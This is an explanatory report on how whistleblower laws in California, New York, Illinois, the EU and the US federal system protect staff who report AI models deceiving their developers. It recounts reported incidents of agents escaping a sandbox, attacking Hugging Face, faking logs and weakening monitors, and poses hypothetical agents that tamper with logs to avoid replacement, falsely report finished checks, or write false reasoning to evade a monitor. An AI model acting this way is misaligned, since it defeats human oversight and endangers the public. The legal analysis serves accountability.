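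A larger change followed the Axios report. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety work was not far enough along by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety and not to any specific incident.

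The announcement came six days after Mills's article, but the article can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model for security reasons. That was probably the same decision. Employees who shared the worries of Mills's sources may still have argued for the delay internally. If so, ordinary escalation worked, but there is no public record of it.

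Anthropic took other steps that bear more directly on deception. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It will also test a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the state of the art, during which nobody may use that model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. This gives researchers some time to find out whether a new model misleads them before it helps to build its successor. Two weeks is short, given how long METR expects a serious investigation to take, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

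Staff may also influence companies by choosing where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that other companies almost always became more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals that copy them would still fall short.

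## State and European laws that protect reports of deception

The public warnings of 2026 did not include transcripts, but a government agency is one of the few outsiders an employee can sometimes lawfully give them to. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Whether a report of model deception qualifies depends on where the employee works, what the model did and whom the employee tells.

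California's SB 53 is the most detailed law of this kind for AI. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

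### When a company must report deception

The statute's text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Only deception counts before anyone is hurt, and it must meet all of these conditions:

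1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer. Lying to a customer doesn't count.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
4. The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last condition uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does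 not count as property damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use.

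A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but aren't named in the penalty clause.

### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

California officials have applied these tests once. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

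KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the result partly to the exclusion for evaluations, since the agents were taking a hacking test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reads the exclusion more narrowly, which fits its wording better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, so deception and an attack on a real company were not behaviours it was meant to elicit.

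Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They also noted that public reports in July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, OpenAI and the outside investigators reported that the agents had planned to fool the scorer. Mission Local also reported that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Hundreds of agents had carried out an autonomous cyberattack, which is one of the listed routes to catastrophe. To meet the risk condition, someone would still have to show a credible path from that attack to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

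So Snow's conclusion was defensible under the law as written, though he reached it without the best evidence about deception. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and for telling whom

Covered employees, the staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, get the widest protection. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and they can report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. In both cases they need reasonable cause to believe what they report.

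Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects only reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 helps them indirectly by imposing new legal duties on companies, since breaching those duties is illegal. The Institute for Law & AI points out that any employee can now report a company for failing to disclose a critical safety incident, making a materially misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, or departing from its published safety framework.

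The last of these may be the most useful to someone who has seen a model deceive people. A covered employee who reports a danger has to connect the deception to a catastrophe, but one who reports a breach of the company's framework only has to compare the company's conduct with its own rules. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model at the High threshold for cyber risk, without the required safeguards against deception and sabotage. An employee with reasonable cause to believe the same thing could have reported it to the state.

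This route favors companies that make vague promises, because a framework that says "may" instead of "must" gives staff and the attorney general less to enforce. However, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification.

Covered employees can report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one. The term probably means California's, because the same law requires that office to summarise these reports every year. "Federal authority" is vaguer, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it includes members of Congress.

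The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services, although Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites members of the public to report critical safety incidents through the office's portal. Section 1102.5 should protect an employee who uses the portal to report a breach of the law, since the office is a government agency. Neither provision clearly protects an employee who uses it to report a danger that breaks no law, so the attorney general is the safer recipient.

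Under SB 53, a company must report incidents involving its frontier models, but a covered employee can also report a danger from the company's smaller general-purpose models. The law also requires frontier developers to inform covered employees of their rights, either through notices at work or in writing each year.

### Three cases of deception

Suppose testers tell an agent that the company is about to replace it, and give it a chance to alter the monitoring logs. In 60 of 200 runs, it alters them and denies having done so. The company doesn't have to report this as an incident, because the testers built the scenario to produce this behaviour. It may still have to mention the result in a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. A large developer must publish such a summary when it releases a model, and must send the emergency office summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of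 internal use, normally every three months.

The clause that protects covered employees does not contain the exclusion for tests. If the company is about to let this agent manage its security systems under the same monitoring, a safety researcher could have reasonable cause to believe a specific danger exists, and could take the test results to the attorney general. A colleague in marketing who saw the same results would need a breach of the law to report, such as a false public statement by the company that its model had never tried to evade monitoring.

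Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to run 50 checks on an internal website, and it runs 38 but reports that all 50 passed. The agent deceived its developer outside of a test, but it did so to look finished, not to get around the company's controls, and the skipped checks have no connection to a catastrophe. The company therefore has no duty to report the incident, and SB 53 does not protect an employee who does. If the engineer's manager dismissed her for reporting it, she would have to rely on the company's own policy, on some other law that the deception had broken, or on California's common-law rule against dismissals that offend public policy. Many of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue resemble this case.

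The last agent maintains the company's networks and holds real passwords. For three weeks it writes false reasoning to get past the monitor while it collects credentials for an electricity company's control systems. Staff discover this on 2 March. The deception targets the developer, defeats its monitoring, happens in ordinary work and could plausibly lead to a cyberattack with enormous damage, so the company must report it to the emergency office by 17 March. If staff find that the agent can already shut off power to hospitals, the company probably has only 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond.

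Covered employees can go to the attorney general on 2 March, because the danger alone is grounds for a report. Other staff are in a weaker position until the 15-day deadline passes, since the company has not yet broken the reporting rule. From 18 March, anyone with reasonable cause to believe that the company filed nothing can report that failure. The Institute for Law & AI sees a benefit in this, because it gives a company that has filed a reason to tell its staff.

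The start of the 15 days could be disputed, because SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when a long investigation ends, while an employee could argue that the company discovered it when it first read the false reasoning.

### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the protected report contributed to the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

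This rule matters most when an employer's motives are mixed, as they may have been when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Korbak's conversations with METR would not be protected, because METR isn't on the list of recipients. His months of warnings inside OpenAI about losing the ability to monitor its agents might be, if he had reasonable cause to link that loss to a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have to show convincingly that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information. Its obvious defence would be the policy breaches it alleges.

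A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other staff from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it cannot stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53 does not mention back pay, punitive damages or permanent reinstatement. Luskin expects this omission to cause more litigation. The Institute for Law & AI is more confident that an employee can recover damages, and the statute lets people combine its remedies with those in other laws. But SB 53 does not void arbitration agreements, so some cases may never reach a judge.

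California's labor commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.002% of a year's revenue, equivalent to a $2 fine for someone earning $100,000 a year. The state's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is a hundred times larger than its own maximum penalty for dismissing the person who revealed it.

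A court order, legal fees, damages and bad publicity would all cost a company more than the fine, so they are probably stronger deterrents. But they depend on a dismissed employee being willing to spend years suing a much richer opponent.

### The objections to SB 53

The protections leave out many people who see model deception. Frontier companies often hire contractors to attack their models and look for flaws. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly covers these contractors, though one who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court that they are an employee. Ganz and Koch add that legislators cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute. An evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement can therefore find a serious danger and have no right under SB 53 to report it to the board or a regulator. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower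 Protections*, also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

The best argument for giving safety staff extra rights is that they are most likely to understand the evidence, so their reports should be better informed. Even if that justifies the extra rights, it is hard to see why a contractor who runs the same tests should have no protection.

Critics also object that the thresholds are too high. A covered employee who expects a model to kill 49 people cannot claim the protection for dangers. The deaths must also come from one incident, so a model that harms hundreds of people separately may not qualify. The definition excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large. The legislature did lower the death threshold, which an earlier version set at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

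Luskin calls the definition of a critical safety incident unprecedented because it requires such dramatic events, but her list of those events omits deception, the only kind of incident that requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena make the better argument that, under the deception clause, a company often can't tell without an investigation whether a model deceived it or whether the risk has risen. Reports are supposed to give the government the information to judge these questions, so it makes little sense to require a report only after the company has answered them.

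In defense of the law, Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Wiener told KQED that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, though he now thinks the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Ziosi (2026) defends the general approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that premature rules can entrench bad policy and late ones leave people exposed, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible start. That is a good argument for a modest law but not for a high bar for reporting, because a law meant to produce evidence produces very little if the most serious known incident doesn't trigger it.

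OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This requirement would address attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model that deceives only its own developer.

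Newsom's order of 18 September could lead to further reporting rules. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require outside evaluators. The recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session. Whether a new rule would cover quiet deception depends on how it defines loss of control, because a model can hide an error while still under human control.

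### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena write that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The three cases above should therefore have the same result in all three states, with only the agent on the electricity network requiring a report. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

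New York differs more in how it protects staff. Its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, covers current and former employees, as well as individual contractors. They can report a practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough.

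A contract tester in New York could therefore report the agent that altered its logs, provided the danger was real and specific. The engineer with the 12 missing checks would still struggle, because an untested web page doesn't endanger anyone. New York also generally expects people to try in good faith to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. A successful claimant can get their job back, lost pay and, if the retaliation was wilful, punitive damages.

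Since 2025, Illinois's general whistleblower law has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith. In both states, the general law therefore protects more reports of model deception than California's AI-specific law. However, most of the leading American developers are headquartered in California, so fewer of their safety staff can use the other two states' laws.

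### Protection in the European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain European laws. Since 2 August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation over the report. This could matter in the AI industry, where couples often work at the same few companies.

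Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. If their employer later punishes them, it has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. People can report to their company or directly to an authority. They can also go public in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public or when the authorities fail to take appropriate action in time. SB 53 does not explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency.

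The directive's main weakness for model deception is that it protects reports of breaches but not reports of dangers that involve no breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks. Developers must also report serious incidents, but only actual harm counts, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The agent collecting passwords for an electricity company would not qualify until it caused such harm. An employee in Paris could still report the developer for failing to assess or reduce the risk.

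| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only covered employees | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff, and relatives at risk |
| Is danger enough without a breach of law? | Yes, if it comes from a catastrophic risk | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Generally not |
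| Must a company report deception that has harmed nobody? | Within 15 days, if it meets every condition | Within 72 hours on the same conditions, from 2027 | Not as a serious incident |
| Does the law protect going public? | Not explicitly | No; it covers supervisors and public bodies | In limited circumstances |

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them follow-up questions through the tool. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns there if no expert agency exists at home.

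An American who reports deception to the EU's AI Office takes a legal risk. The office is not a federal authority under SB 53, and European law probably would not protect someone employed in San Francisco from dismissal by a Californian company. Anonymity would be that person's main protection.

### What the agencies can do with a report

| Recipient | What it can receive | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
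| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports from companies and the public; companies' summaries of internal risk | Review reports and pass them to other authorities |
| California attorney general | Reports from staff, including through a state whistleblower hotline | Sue for up to $1 million per violation; pass reports on |
| New York's RAISE Act office, in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports from companies, from 2027 | Oversee compliance; the attorney general can sue for penalties |
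| European AI Office | Reports from companies, staff and the public | Demand documents, test models, require changes or withdrawal, and fine companies |

California's emergency office must review what companies send, but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a report reveals a danger but no breach. So a covered employee could make a protected report about a deceptive model to an office that can do little except forward it. The statute tells the office to set up a way for companies to submit summaries of their risk assessments and leaves the contents largely to the companies, so it doesn't obviously support Ganz and Koch's view that the office can at least force companies to give detailed assessments.

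The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can use other laws, so a report that falls outside SB 53 could still give him evidence for cases such as his November suit against OpenAI. His office has also said it is hiring an AI expert, and it would need one to distinguish deception by a model from a mistake.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also act on a report of a danger if the danger showed that a company had neglected its duties.

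None of these agencies appears to have announced receiving a report of model deception from an employee, though they may have received some. California exempts incident reports from companies and reports from covered employees from its public records law, which protects the people who send them but also keeps outsiders from learning whether the system works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but in the state's view SB 53 did not require it to.

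From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. A low count would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that models rarely deceive their developers in the way the law describes, that companies read the conditions strictly, or that staff don't trust the agencies enough to report to them.

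## United States federal law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A researcher who reports a deceptive model from an office in Texas usually cannot rely on California's or New York's protections, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Congress has passed many separate statutes, each for particular workers or a particular kind of wrongdoing, and none was written for AI safety. The statutes most useful to staff at an AI company concern fraud.

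### Reports of fraud

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report conduct they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, fraud against shareholders, or a breach of any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Employees can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, so an engineer who tells only her manager is protected. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* lists the act among the laws that may help staff of listed companies with AI products. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended the act's protection to employees of private contractors that work for listed companies.

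Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days of the complaint. She needs to show only that her report contributed to the punishment, not that the employer intended to retaliate, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). That would help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, where the company holds most of the evidence of motive. But OpenAI was not a listed company, and a warning about losing the ability to monitor agents is not a report of fraud.

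The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. It applies to private companies too, since they also sell securities to investors. An employee can sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department first, and gets double back pay if they win.

The Supreme Court limited this protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers and lost his job before he had told the SEC. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, so the justices held unanimously that he couldn't sue under it. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley.

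AI companies encourage staff to raise concerns internally first. An employee of a private AI company who follows that advice and loses her job before writing to the SEC has no claim under either statute. If she writes to the SEC on the same day she tells her manager, Dodd-Frank protects her, even if the company punishes her only for the internal report. This is one reason to see a lawyer before raising a concern internally.

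Another route is the False Claims Act, which lets an insider sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and share in any money recovered, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. The act has its own ban on retaliation. An engineer might use it if her company sold a model to a federal agency and certified it as reliable while holding transcripts that showed otherwise. The act rarely helps with the earliest signs of deception because a model still in training has no buyer.

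### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic publicly filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026, and its shares were trading by 24 November. This gave its staff the Sarbanes-Oxley protection that American employees of Google and Meta already had. Appeals courts have held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect people who work abroad, so Google DeepMind's researchers in London depend on British law.

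Securities law mostly requires companies to tell investors the truth, so a company can sell a dangerous product without defrauding investors if it discloses the danger. Anthropic's filing warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An employee who tells the SEC only that a Claude model deceives its testers is therefore reporting a kind of risk that Anthropic has already disclosed to investors in general terms.

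The more specific a company's claim, the easier it is to contradict. Suppose a publicly traded developer tells investors that its monitors reliably catch models that hide their actions, and an engineer finds that one model evaded them in a third of its coding sessions. If reasonable investors would consider that important, the company may have misled them. The engineer can report this without showing that the model could hurt anybody.

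A company can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on these grounds. Alphabet had left its risk warnings unchanged after finding a flaw in its Google+ social network that exposed users' data. A developer could face a similar lawsuit if it warns that its models "may" deceive people when it already has evidence of serious deception. Most of the incidents in METR's catalogue would be too minor to matter to investors.

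Listed companies must by law have procedures for escalating important information to the people who write their public filings. In 2023 the game maker Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, one of which was that it had no such procedures for staff complaints about workplace misconduct. An employee could argue by analogy that a company breaks the same rule if findings of model deception never get beyond the safety team, but that argument is untested. Listed companies must also let staff send anonymous complaints to the board's audit committee, but only about accounting and auditing.

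Even if a report to the SEC led to a correction, shareholders might be unable to change what the company does. Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of shareholder votes, and its trust can elect most of the board.

### Whom and what S. 1792 would cover

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would give AI workers a federal protection that does not depend on fraud. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for their work and sets no minimum revenue or computing power, so it would apply to a start-up or a hospital that uses AI as well as to OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but the original text already includes them.

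That definition does not cover unpaid outside evaluators. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, for example, so it could cut off Transluce's access in response to a report to Congress without violating the act.

The bill protects reports on two subjects:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". Leaving a model's weights on a poorly protected server would count, even if it broke no law.
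- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that workers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only act in good faith. The bill's own test is whether the worker "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies, which requires more than good faith. A sincere suspicion based on one odd transcript might not meet that test.

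Workers could report to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone "working for the employer" who they reasonably believe can investigate or act. That includes a safety team but may not include an outside director on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because directors who oversee a company don't necessarily work for it. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

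The bill also protects people who assist an official investigation. Lau and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards. The bill would protect staff who helped with such an inquiry.

S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts, so if an employee gives an agency a confidential transcript, the company may argue that she broke trade secret law. Federal law exempts reports of suspected lawbreaking from trade secret liability, but the bill does not extend that exemption to reports of danger alone. An employee reporting only a danger would therefore be safer describing what she saw and letting investigators demand the transcript.

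### From the Labor Department to court

A worker who suffered retaliation would go through these stages:

1. She files a complaint with the Labor Department under rules borrowed from an aviation whistleblower law. That law has a 90-day deadline, which would probably apply here.
2. The department investigates. The burdens of proof are the same as under SB 53, so her report need only have contributed to the punishment. The department can order the company to take her back while the dispute continues.
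3. If the department hasn't reached a final decision after 180 days, and she hasn't delayed it in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim. That limit applies to the court action, and it is cut to three years from when the worker knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Workers must complain to the Labor Department before they can go to court, so the 90-day deadline for that complaint probably matters most. A researcher dismissed on 1 October would have until 30 December to complain.

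A worker who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would have lost $600,000 in pay, so the company would owe her $1.2 million plus interest. It is less clear how a court would treat lost equity, which can be worth much more than the salary.

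No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration first. OpenAI's old exit papers, which waived retaliation claims and required arbitration, would not have blocked a case under the act. But the bill doesn't protect public criticism, so a company could still pay a departing researcher to promise not to criticise it in the press. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, presents the bill as a response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, but the bill deals with only part of that problem.

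| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose staff? | Listed companies and their contractors | Any company | Any employer in commerce, including its contractors |
| What must the report concern? | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Possible securities violations | A security failure, a breach of federal law involving AI, or a poor response to a danger |
| Is an internal report enough? | Yes | No | Yes |
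| Where does a claim start? | Labor Department, within 180 days | Federal court | Labor Department, probably within 90 days |
| How much back pay? | The amount lost | Double | Double |
| Can a contract require arbitration? | No | Some courts allow it | No |

### Would a report of model deception qualify?

If nobody has broken federal law, a report of deception would usually have to fit the bill's clause on dangers. That clause defines the violation as the company's failure to respond to a danger, so a worker needs a reasonable belief both that the danger is substantial and specific and that the company has not dealt with it properly. This is narrower than the description by Sayidali and colleagues, who say the bill protects employees who disclose a danger.

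Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific" in cases about government employees. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after she told a newspaper that patrols were too thin. In 2008 a federal appeals court decided that such cases depend on how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Two years later it found that part of her warning, about traffic safety on a parkway, qualified, without requiring a minimum number of deaths.

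By this measure, "the model lies" is specific about behaviour but vague about harm. A report would be much stronger if it explained what the model could do, for example that an agent which falsifies its logs is about to take over a chemical plant's alarm system.

A company's response to a danger can affect whether the act protects an employee who reports it. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken its monitoring systems, according to a Financial Times report that Lau and colleagues cite. Suppose an engineer had found this first and told a congressional committee. If OpenAI had already stopped the agents and restored the monitors, the act might not protect her, because the company had dealt with the danger. If a manager had left the agents running without monitors to meet a deadline, she would have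 a much stronger case, provided the agents had access to something important.

The bill's wording may not protect the first person to raise an alarm. When an engineer tells her manager about a deceptive model on the day she finds it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond badly. Under a literal reading of the bill, her report doesn't concern a violation, and the company could dismiss her for it. A court might well reject that reading, because the bill expressly protects reports to supervisors. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

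The bill doesn't define an "appropriate" response either. A judge could compare the company's response to its own safety framework, or to the ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents that federal agencies published on 16 October. Those include keeping monitoring systems out of agents' reach.

Some deception would qualify in other ways. An agent that secretly gave outsiders a way to copy a model's weights would have created a security vulnerability, so the person reporting it would not need to show a wider danger. A company that advertised a model as honest while its own tests showed otherwise might break the federal ban on deceptive business practices. An agent that falsely claims to have finished 50 checks on an internal website would normally fit none of these categories, so an engineer who reported it would have no more federal protection than today.

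### The bill in Congress, May 2025 to December 2026

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Coons's office described the bill as protecting disclosures of lawbreaking and of "failures to respond to substantial dangers", which matches the bill's text. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), H.R. 3460, on the same day. It defines a security vulnerability and a violation the same way as the Senate bill.

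Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, led by Bill Cassidy. A coalition of 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The groups argued that insiders' disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

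In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt had failed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. It is unclear whether Grassley's was one of the two, or who objected to it.

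Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. By 26 November, the House version had not had a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The defence bill was therefore the most realistic remaining way to pass the whistleblower protections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push in November to add limits on chip exports to the defence bill. The whistleblower amendment would have to be included in the same final text.

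### Objections and proposed changes

The public arguments against federal AI safety laws are mostly about regulation in general. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said the objection he hears to safety rules is competition with China, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. S. 1792 would make it riskier for a developer to punish someone who speaks up, but it does not require the developer to test, publish or delay anything, so neither argument applies well to it.

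Employers could make a better case against the bill's wording. It defines AI to include any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and the duty to respond "appropriately" gives them little guidance. A retailer that dismissed a worker for poor performance might have to defend itself in court because the worker once complained about a scheduling program. The bill slightly reduces this risk by excluding common products with AI built in, such as word processors. Congress could narrow the definition without weakening protection at frontier developers.

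Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal but think that the current bills do not address some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. They want Congress to adopt tools from other federal whistleblower laws. The SEC's programme has two that S. 1792 lacks. One is Rule 21F-17, which lets the agency act against a contract that discourages reports before anyone has suffered retaliation. Under S. 1792, only a worker whom the employer has already punished or threatened can bring a case, so a clause that frightened everyone into silence might go unchallenged.

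Financial rewards are the other tool. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, but Legal 500 notes that S. 1792 has no such reward. Copying the SEC's scheme would do little for most reports of deception, because there is no penalty to share if the company has broken no law. Congress would need to set aside a separate fund to reward those reports.

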